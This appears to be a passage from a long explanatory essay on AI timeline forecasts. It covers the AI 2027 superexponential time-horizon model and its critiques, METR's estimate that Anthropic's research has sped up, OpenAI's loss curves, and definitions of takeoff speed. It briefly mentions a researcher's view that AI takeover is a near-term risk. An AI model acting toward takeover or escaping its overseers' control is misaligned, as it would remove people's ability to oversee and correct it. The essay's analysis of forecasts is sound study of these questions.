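| Doublings | Growth in the horizon | Months if every doubling takes 7 | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024× | 70 | 45.6 |
| 20 | about a million× | 140 | 61.5 |
| 30 | about a billion× | 210 | 67.0 |
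| 50 | about 10¹⁵× | 350 | 69.6 |
| No limit | infinite | never | 70 |

The horizon becomes infinite when an exponential with the same first doubling time would finish its tenth doubling. This follows from the 10% reduction in each doubling time alone. The data only determine how long the first doubling takes, which sets the date. With the 4.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic used, the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after April 2025, in January 2029.

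The choice of 10% matters as much as the starting pace. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before, the curve reaches infinity after 90 months. With a 15% reduction, it does so after 30 months. The original model used 10% in every superexponential run, and Lifland added a range in May 2025.

Smoothed between doublings, this curve is hyperbolic and follows dA/dt = kA^r, with r about 1.15. The model therefore made a stronger assumption than the word "superexponential" implies.

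The choice of threshold also matters less when the horizon is forecast to become infinite soon. Lifland's threshold of ten years is about 80 times Jurkovic's. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's threshold after 45 months and Lifland's after 73. With shrinking doubling times, it would reach them after 29 and 37 months, which reduces the gap from more than two years to less than eight months.

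Lifland put more weight on the second method, which adds up the estimated time needed to overcome each of a series of obstacles and depends less on the shape of the curve. His median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 by the first method and December 2028 by the second.

### Why doublings might get shorter

Lifland and Jurkovic's empirical reason for expecting doubling times to shrink was that METR had found a doubling time of about 3.5 months since 2024, compared with seven months since 2019. They noted that this finding rested on few data points. It is evidence that the growth rate had risen, but a single switch from a slow exponential to a faster one would explain it as well as continually shrinking doubling times would.

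Their conceptual reason was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes planning, splitting work into parts and noticing mistakes, skills that a system can reuse at every level of a project. This is plausible, but it doesn't imply that doubling times shrink by any particular percentage.

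The third reason is that a time horizon growing exponentially never becomes infinite. METR's original paper argued that an AI able to do every task an expert can, however long, at a given success rate would have an infinite time horizon at that rate. If such an AI ever exists, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic themselves doubted this argument, noting in a footnote that METR grades AI on its absolute success rate, so the horizon stays finite as long as success keeps falling with task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the same objection from METR's formula, in which the 50% horizon can become infinite only if success stops depending on task length. When the post compares curves on METR's 50% horizons, with a penalty for extra parameters, the exponential and the hyperbola get nearly equal weights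 of 0.55 and 0.45.

The post proposes a different measure, the longest task length up to which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This measure can easily become infinite because human success also falls with task length. The hyperbola gets 99% of the weight on this measure, though the weights are sensitive to which early models the author includes. An infinite value would also mean less here, since according to an addendum, Claude Opus 4.5 had already roughly matched the rate at which the testers' success declines, and nobody would have called that model a superhuman coder.

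By December 2025, the AI Futures Project had come to think that an infinite horizon was likely even at a fixed 80% success rate. In one of its thought experiments, a human coder sped up 100 times can try a task 100 times in the time allowed and recognise a success. If each try has a 2% chance of working, at least one will work 87% of the time.

The argument holds only if human success stays above some minimum at every task length. Extrapolating METR's human results suggests that people succeed on about 3% of month-long tasks, and on fewer than the necessary 1.6% of tasks a few months longer. A coder sped up a million times could complete much longer tasks, but still not tasks of every length if human success keeps falling towards zero. The extrapolation is weak because METR's testers had little incentive to finish long tasks and none of the tasks took months.

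Even if the horizon becomes infinite one day, we can infer little from that about its growth now. It could double every four months until it reached several years, by which time coding might already be automated, and only then start doubling faster. The AI Futures Project accepts that this is conceivable, but expects the faster growth to appear earlier.

### The critique by titotal

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a physicist, published a critique of the model. One objection was that "superexponential" describes a whole family of curves, and that the model used one that must reach infinity, with little justification for that choice. Titotal fitted two three-parameter superexponential curves to METR's data, and they fit almost equally well. The curve with shrinking doubling times became infinite before 2030, while the other had a horizon of a few months at that date.

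Another objection was that the starting horizon hardly matters. The time to reach an infinite horizon, T/(1 − d), does not depend on it, so a model that can only do 15-nanosecond tasks gets there on the same day as one that can do 15-minute tasks, if the first doubling takes equally long. titotal took this to show that the date came from the curve rather than from any measured ability.

The critique also found that the "exponential" branch of the model wasn't exponential over time. Its doubling time would have been constant, but the model also assumed that AI would speed up research, which made growth superexponential in every branch. AI 2027 used "exponential" to mean exponential relative to effective compute, and its text now includes a qualifier.

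A chart that the forecasters circulated caused more confusion. Its caption stated that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%, and titotal showed that the line had not come from the model. The AI Futures Project later found that the line did not match its caption either. In the group's formula for the line, the logarithm of the horizon grows slightly faster than exponentially. That curve is steeply superexponential but finite at every date, whereas the horizon in the model behind the forecast becomes infinite at a finite date.

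### The reply and the new model

The AI Futures Project answered the point about nanoseconds by tying the doubling time to the horizon instead of the calendar. If doublings get shorter as the horizon grows, a system with a much shorter horizon should have a much longer doubling time. Getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If the doubling time is 4.5 months at 15 minutes, then on the same curve it is about 16 years at 15 nanoseconds. A system with a 15-nanosecond horizon would therefore take about 163 years to reach an infinite horizon.

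This is a good answer to the objection as titotal put it. It also makes the curve easier to test, because the curve now implies what past doubling times should have been. METR estimates that GPT-3 had a two-second horizon. Extended back from April 2025, the curve reaches two seconds in mid-2019, about a year before GPT-3 came out. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives a date in late 2021, more than a year after the release. The group attributes its curve's good fit to the past largely to luck, and gives little weight to models as old as GPT-3.

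The reply contains better evidence against the fixed percentage than the critique did. Lifland first estimated how hard various steps would be, then worked out what those estimates implied for the curve. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less time than the last, while comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30% less. His estimates therefore suggest that the curve bends too early and not sharply enough later. He kept the fixed percentage because he found no better function that was equally simple.

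The group paid titotal $500 for pointing out errors. The most important was a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research along the way, and fixing it moved the median date by nine months. After the group made all the corrections suggested by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of its own, Lifland's median from the time-horizon method went from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

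The AI Futures Project released a rebuilt model, the *AI Futures Model*, on December 30, 2025. With Lifland's median settings, it forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old model did with shrinking doubling times. About two of those years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs each added about one more year.

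The group kept the superexponential curve when it delayed its forecast, and said it should originally have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%. The new model measures each doubling by the effective compute it requires, so the curve reaches infinity later if computing power grows more slowly. In Lifland's median setting, each doubling requires 8% less effective compute than the last.

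Kokotajlo tested how much the shape of the growth curve mattered, using a slightly easier milestone called the automated coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Replacing the superexponential with an exponential delayed his forecast by five years, to 2034. Keeping the exponential but using the recent doubling time of about four months moved the forecast to 2030, offsetting four of those five years.

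Kokotajlo also doubted that the recent speed-up was the start of a superexponential trend. Progress on other benchmarks had sped up at the same time, including some for which the theory does not predict acceleration. He thought a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning was a likelier cause, and that companies could not sustain that pace of expansion.

### Checks against events

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The comparison is useful because few forecasters publish predictions specific enough to grade, but it measures the pace of progress and can't test whether doubling times are shrinking.

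If the horizon follows the shrinking-doubling curve at 75% of the original speed, the first doubling takes six months, and the horizon grows 7.7-fold in 16 months. An exponential that doubles every 5.4 months grows by the same amount in that time, and the two curves differ by only about 8% at month 8. By month 60, the shrinking-doubling curve has become infinite, while the exponential has grown about 2,100-fold.

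Measured doubling times are a more direct check. If the original curve had held from April 2025, the doubling time would have shrunk to about two and a half months by November 2026. METR's figure for public models that month was 3.6 months, almost the same as the 3.5 months that Lifland and Jurkovic had quoted for the period from 2024. The two figures look like fast exponential growth with a steady doubling time, but METR changed its tasks in between, and its figures are averages over many months. Other estimates for 2024 alone are nearer six months, which would mean that doubling times did get shorter.

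The forecasts moved earlier again during 2026, mostly because the estimated doubling time shrank. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

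In August the group stopped relying mainly on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of titotal's case in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses" because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and because people who disagree about the shape of the trend get vastly different dates.

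The forecasters now preferred a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was currently 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would require an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Requiring an uplift of 40 instead would delay the date by only about five more months, and uplift never becomes infinite at a finite date. The weak point is the data, since *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* draws partly on surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up.

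### The update of November 2026

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such a system a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

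The biggest single influence was METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even their most aggressive forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the date in several ways:

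| What they extended | Assumption about growth | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing research directions and experiments | straight line at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Researchers' own reports of their speed-up | exponential | mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | recent trend continues | late 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per point of a capability index | the gain per point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
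| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | AI speeds up AI research further | February 2027 |

The straight line in the first row assumes no further acceleration and still reaches the milestone in 2027. The recent pace is therefore enough to produce the date, so the group does not need shrinking doubling times or an infinite horizon.

METR's estimate is some evidence about the shape of growth, because a doubled pace means that growth has not been steady. But a single comparison of the current pace with an earlier one can't show whether progress will stay at the new pace or keep accelerating. The speed-up that METR describes comes from AI helping with research, whereas the 10% in the 2025 model represented the idea that long tasks are inherently easier to extend. The model counted help with research separately. Lifland and colleagues used a second date only once,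 adding a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, and their full model then gave later dates than it did with the November figure alone.

Forecasters who had never used the curve reacted to the same report. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a risk of AI takeover within a year, and many sceptics. The forecasters who agree with the AI Futures Project add little independent support, since much of their agreement goes back to one estimate.

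The update's subtitle says that the intelligence explosion will happen in 2027 "after all", which could lead readers to think the original model was right. That model predicted a superhuman coder in August 2027, but its code had a bug and it overstated how much early AI systems would help. Fixing these errors moved the date to late 2029, and a more careful model moved it to the end of 2031. If a superhuman researcher does arrive in 2027, the original model will have given the closest date despite being the worst of the three.

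A forecast based on a well-supported curve can be wrong just as easily. If the horizon starts at 15 minutes in April 2025 and grows exponentially, it reaches Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half in early 2031 if it doubles every seven months, and in spring 2028 if it doubles every 3.6 months. Both forecasts assume exponential growth, but their dates differ by almost three years.

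## Claims in 2026 that progress has sped up

Several claims in 2026 held that AI progress was accelerating. METR, for example, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, which led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecast dates forward. "Accelerating" has at least three meanings in these claims. It can mean that progress jumped to a higher level and then continued at its old pace, that it settled at a faster pace, or that its pace keeps rising.

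Suppose a capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks, stands at 100 and has been rising by 15 points a year. This year it rises by 30.

| What happened | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-off jump of 15 points, then the old pace | 130 | 145 | 190 |
| A new steady pace of 30 points a year | 130 | 160 | 250 |
| A pace that rises by another 15 points every year | 130 | 175 | 400 |

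"Progress doubled this year" is true in all three cases, but the scores after five years are very different. These indices behave roughly like the logarithm of the time horizon, so a steeper straight line means that the horizon is growing exponentially at a faster rate. Growth in the horizon is superexponential only if the line keeps getting steeper.

### Fitting a line with a bend

The usual way to look for a trend break is to fit two straight segments that meet at a break date:

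y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the score, t is the date and τ is the break date. The last term is zero until τ, so the slope is b before the break and b + c afterwards. For any τ, least squares gives the best a, b and c, so a computer can try every plausible τ and keep the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

The segments of this curve must meet, so it can't show a jump. If the score jumped and then kept rising at its old pace, the second segment would have to be steeper to reach the higher points, and an analyst would report a speedup that didn't happen. Allowing for a jump takes a fifth adjustable number.

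Searching for the best τ also makes it easier to mistake noise for a break. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, applying it to ten independent dates would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is below 40% but well above 5%. Statisticians therefore require a bigger improvement in fit. In the simplest case, a shift in the average of a long series, the usual test statistic must exceed 3.8 if the analyst chose the date beforehand, and nearly 9 if the analyst searched the middle 70% of the record for it.

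Another safeguard is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a curve for each adjustable number. A bend adds two such numbers (c and τ), so with 13 data points it has to cut the squared errors by about a third to beat a straight line. Testing the curve on data not used in the fit is safer still, as is using evidence other than the chart to decide where the break falls.

### Three measures that sped up and one that didn't

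Epoch AI used all of these safeguards in its April 2026 study of whether capabilities had accelerated. The four measures were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and scored their predictions for the following six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the process.

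For every measure except WeirdML, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models scored higher as soon as they appeared in 2024, and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Progress had therefore accelerated, but Epoch AI could not tell whether it was still accelerating, because several curves that bend upward also predicted well.

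Epoch AI assigned each model to a line by its type rather than by searching for the best break date, so this result is less likely to reflect a chance break. Chance could still have contributed, because Epoch AI chose the division after the speed-up had become visible. The division also can't isolate a cause, because over the same few months developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power while answering.

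More frequent releases can also make progress look faster on a chart of record scores. Epoch AI checked for this by estimating a score for every day between releases, and its main conclusions held.

A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on training for such conditions. But the record includes only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change in the trend could easily go undetected. The measures on which progress did speed up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The study is therefore good evidence that progress on checkable tasks sped up in 2024, but weak evidence about other tasks.

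### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The claim that got the most attention in 2026 was about a later speed-up at a single company. On November 5, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study behind the report, did not measure whether new models appear twice as often or take half as long to build, which is how a reader might understand the quote.

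METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

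The confidence interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models get fewer and fewer questions wrong.

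METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, this matches the 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone that the AI Futures Project used. METR thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025, but it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

A slope gives the pace of progress but not its cause, so the 80% attribution has to rest on other evidence. Most of that evidence is secret, so outsiders can argue about the slope but have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

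### Other lines through the same points

METR published a chart of AECI scores, and readers soon fitted their own trend lines to it, including dprkay, who tried several. On METR's line, the recent pace is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before. But Anthropic introduced a family of larger models, Mythos, in 2026, and a larger model might simply start at a higher level. If the fit allows a jump in scores at Mythos, the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. If the new slope starts ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from using Mythos, the ratio is 1.69.

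The smaller Opus models alone have recently improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. The two lines can't both continue for long, because Opus would overtake the larger models. dprkay suspects that Opus is catching up because it is trained on Mythos outputs, which would be a temporary effect.

dprkay guesses that the pace is now about twice the old one but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. A series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, would amount to superexponential growth in the time horizon. dprkay also allows that the differences may be noise, since the error bars are large.

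In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, the blogger nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's speed-up is just the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI, rather than of AI assistance. OpenAI's scores on the ECI began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up on top of the one from reasoning models, scores should now be rising about four times as fast as they did originally, but each company has sped up only once.

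This fits METR's view that factors other than AI probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, but it conflicts with METR's view of the pace in October 2026, which depends on the redacted evidence. If the speed-up came from a one-time gain from a new training method, the line should stay straight at the new slope, whereas growing help from AI should make it keep steepening.

Adding companies' figures together can also produce acceleration in the total when no single company has accelerated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the growth rate of total revenue rose as Anthropic's share increased. Suppose one firm's revenue starts at 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, and another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first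 year, 4.9-fold in the second, 6.4-fold in the third and 8-fold in the fourth. The total grows superexponentially although each firm's growth is exactly exponential. Similarly, a chart of the best score from any company will bend upward when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

### A safety threshold of "twice as fast"

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must be a plausible reason for the speedup.

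In August, Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in a securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

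The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the range of 1.1 to 2.9 in METR's later analysis. The choice of index can matter even more, because the threshold makes sense only on a scale where normal progress is a straight line. If Anthropic counted the hours added to its models' time horizon each year, a time horizon that kept doubling every seven months would cross the threshold after seven months, even though its growth rate hadn't changed.

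Whether progress has sped up can depend on the scale used to measure it. On the difficulty scale that Nguyen and Fithian fitted, the step from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is much smaller than the step from 30 minutes to 300. If a developer took a year over each step, progress would be constant on a logarithmic scale of the horizon but would accelerate sharply on the difficulty scale.

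The size of the speed-up also depends on the baseline. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, but METR used a single slope for the nineteen months before October 2025. If that slope was 15 points a year and the fastest sustained rate was 20, a pace of 29 would be 1.9 times the slope but only 1.45 times the fastest sustained rate. A policy that requires action when the rate of progress doubles should therefore specify the index, the models it includes and the baseline in advance.

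### From one doubling to compounding

Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted report. She argues in her post that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Her argument starts with how much AI must already be helping.

Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better algorithms, so algorithms alone can double its growth rate only if their contribution more than doubles. If the two contribute equally, for example, the algorithmic contribution has to triple. Cotra estimates that it must rise by a factor of 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

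Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI assistance doesn't give them more of it. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that output varies as the square root of labour. Algorithmic progress at 2 to 3 times the old rate then requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. If output instead varied as labour to the power 0.3, it would require 10 to 39 times as much, and at a power of 0.7, only 2.7 to 4.8 times.

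Cotra estimates about tenfold after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. That is consistent with the roughly twelvefold figure Anthropic's employees informally report, but the calculation could have fit many other figures. It also starts from METR's attribution to AI, so it isn't separate evidence for that attribution.

These claims concern how much AI helps today. Progress compounds only if better models speed up research further, which produces still better models sooner. The doubling of the pace that METR describes is compatible with compounding, but also with a pace that stays constant from now on. The table below starts from twice the old pace and shows future progress, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

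| What happens to the pace | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| It doubles every calendar year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| It doubles with every two years' worth of progress | 1.2 | 3.4 | infinite after 17 months |

After six months, the scenarios differ by about 0.2 years of progress at the old rate, or three points on AECI, a difference that would be hard to detect. After two years, the last scenario has passed the date at which its equation reaches infinity.

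Diminishing returns make compounding harder than the table suggests. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency requires doubling all the research work done so far, and that hiring doubles the human workforce every year. Efficiency then doubles once a year. If AI now makes everyone permanently eight times as productive, efficiency doubles 3.2 times in the first year, 1.5 times in the second and 1.2 times in the third. The pace falls back towards one doubling a year, though efficiency stays higher than it would have been without AI. To keep progress at twice the old pace, the productivity uplift from AI would have to double every year.

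Cotra makes the same point about rising uplift, and uses it to argue that today's uplift must be larger than the one that first doubled the pace. The point also means that her extrapolation requires rapid growth in uplift, which in this example has to more than double every year for the pace to rise any further. Uplift might grow that fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Researchers at Anthropic also described early signs that AI might soon make important contributions to model training on its own, though METR found that AI could not yet do this.

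机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists later AECI scores for three of Anthropic's unreleased models: 175.8 in August, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. They rose 10.5 points in about three months, or 42 a year, well above METR's 29. But 6 of those points came in the first month and 4.5 in the next two, so the pace fell from about 72 points a year to 27. Three scores over one autumn are too few to show whether the slope is still steepening.

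### Seven times faster, in one unit

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own codebase that the models had not seen in training. Cotra and Denain fitted a two-segment line to the data for METR, leaving out an unreleased model. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has also given a range of four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend.

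The measurement may be flawed. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that there was little test data, that Toby Ord suspects the shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch to longer ones would have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the later break look sharper.

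Even if every loss value is right, "seven times" applies only to loss. In perplexity, the exponential of the loss, the recent fall is about 6.5 times as fast as the earlier one. Another natural unit is equivalent compute, the amount of extra computing power that would have lowered the loss as much with unchanged algorithms and data. Under the scaling law in which the loss above a floor E varies as compute to the power −α,

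growth rate of equivalent compute = yearly fall in loss / (α(L − E))

The conversion needs a typical loss for each period. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904 and GPT-6.2 Astra's was 0.761, so 0.90 is reasonable for the slow period and 0.82 for the fast one. The table uses an α of 0.15, the value from the original Chinchilla fit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the loss floor for its code.

| Assumed floor E | Equivalent compute per year, before | Equivalent compute per year, after | Ratio of growth rates |
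|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2× | 3.6× | 7.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 26× | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.1× | 5,800× | 12 |

The ratio in the last column doesn't depend on α, but it depends on the floor, because a given fall in loss is harder to achieve when less removable loss remains. The yearly multiples depend heavily on both α and the floor. A floor of 0.7 gives an absurd result, which suggests that the real floor is lower or that an exponent fitted to general text doesn't apply to OpenAI's code.

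Ord cites estimates that effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. The recent pace is below that if the floor is 0 and above it if the floor is 0.5. The earlier pace is far below it in every row, so the slow period before 2026 may be the unusual one.

### Delayed work arriving at once

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives roughly this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used computing power that was already available. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

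The loss values are compatible with this. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026, the loss fell by 0.143, an average of about 0.057 a year. A steady fall at that rate would have reached the same loss without any break. That rate is 2.6 times the slow rate, not seven times. The larger GPT-4.5, from early 2025, had a loss of 0.876, close to that of GPT-5.5 a year later. OpenAI could therefore train a model with a loss that low well before the break, but didn't use a model that large for the ones that followed.

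If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up. So far the decline hasn't slowed. The unreleased model that METR left out of its fit has a loss of 0.732, which is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra. That gap equals about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate, or sixteen months at the old one. But this is only one model, and its lower loss could still be part of OpenAI's catching up.

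Anthropic had no such delay, so its loss provides a comparison. Kaplan published a chart of it on December 4 in response to OpenAI. As 机器之心 reads the chart, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. It then fell to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November, or about 0.043 a year. The recent decline is about twice as steep, although including an unreleased model at the end makes it look somewhat steeper than it would if only released models were compared.

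*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. METR also concluded that Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggested that part of the difference arises because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's account of why OpenAI's ratio is so large, but delayed work at OpenAI can't explain the smaller acceleration at Anthropic.

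### Why capability indices show no matching break

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, the MCI, has a trend break at the time when OpenAI's base models supposedly began to improve much faster, though one might be expected. The scores that 机器之心 lists show how base models could improve faster without causing such a break. Between GPT-4o and o3, released eleven months apart, the loss fell only from 0.904 to 0.902, but the AECI score rose from 127 to 149, or about 24 points a year. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about a year and a half later, the loss fell by 0.141, but the score rose more slowly, by 27 points or about 17 a year.

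In a research note of December 5, three METR researchers offered a possible explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as the working a reasoning model writes before it answers. Getting better at this can raise benchmark scores even when the base model hardly changes, and the indices let models use output tokens flexibly. Under this explanation, OpenAI's progress would have come mainly from better use of tokens until 2025, and more from better base models in 2026. One source would have sped up as the other slowed, so their sum kept rising at a fairly steady rate.

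METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its reports. The hypothesis fits the scores of GPT-4o and o3 well, but it was partly based on those scores. A direct test would give every model the same small limit on output tokens. If the explanation is right, an index built from those results should show a break in early 2026.

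## Discontinuous, fast and slow takeoff

The claims of 2026 were mostly about the slope of a trend line. An older dispute is about whether AI will jump above its trend, gaining decades' worth of progress in one step, and about how long takeoff will last once AI is roughly human-level. People often use "discontinuous" to mean fast and "continuous" to mean slow, although whether progress jumps is a separate question from how fast it is.

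### Three definitions that come apart

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by how long a system takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to intelligence that far exceeds that of all humanity combined. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Matthew Barnett summarises this and other definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*.

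Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defines takeoff speed by world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year, and fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, more than six times the present rate, so even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would produce an economy unlike any in history. Barnett adds a third possibility, "no takeoff", in which output never doubles in a year.

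The research group AI Impacts measures jumps rather than speed. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the size of a discontinuity, a jump above the past trend, as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier pace. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.)

The three definitions can disagree about the same events, as in these invented scenarios:

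| Scenario | Bostrom | Christiano | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output doubles in four years, later in one. AI goes from human level to far beyond it in two years, on trend | moderate | slow | no jump |
| The same, but AI covers the distance in two days, still on trend | fast | slow | no jump |
| AI reaches human level 50 years ahead of trend, then needs 30 years to go far beyond it. Output never doubles in one year | slow | no takeoff | 50-year jump |

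### Why nobody can test for mathematical continuity

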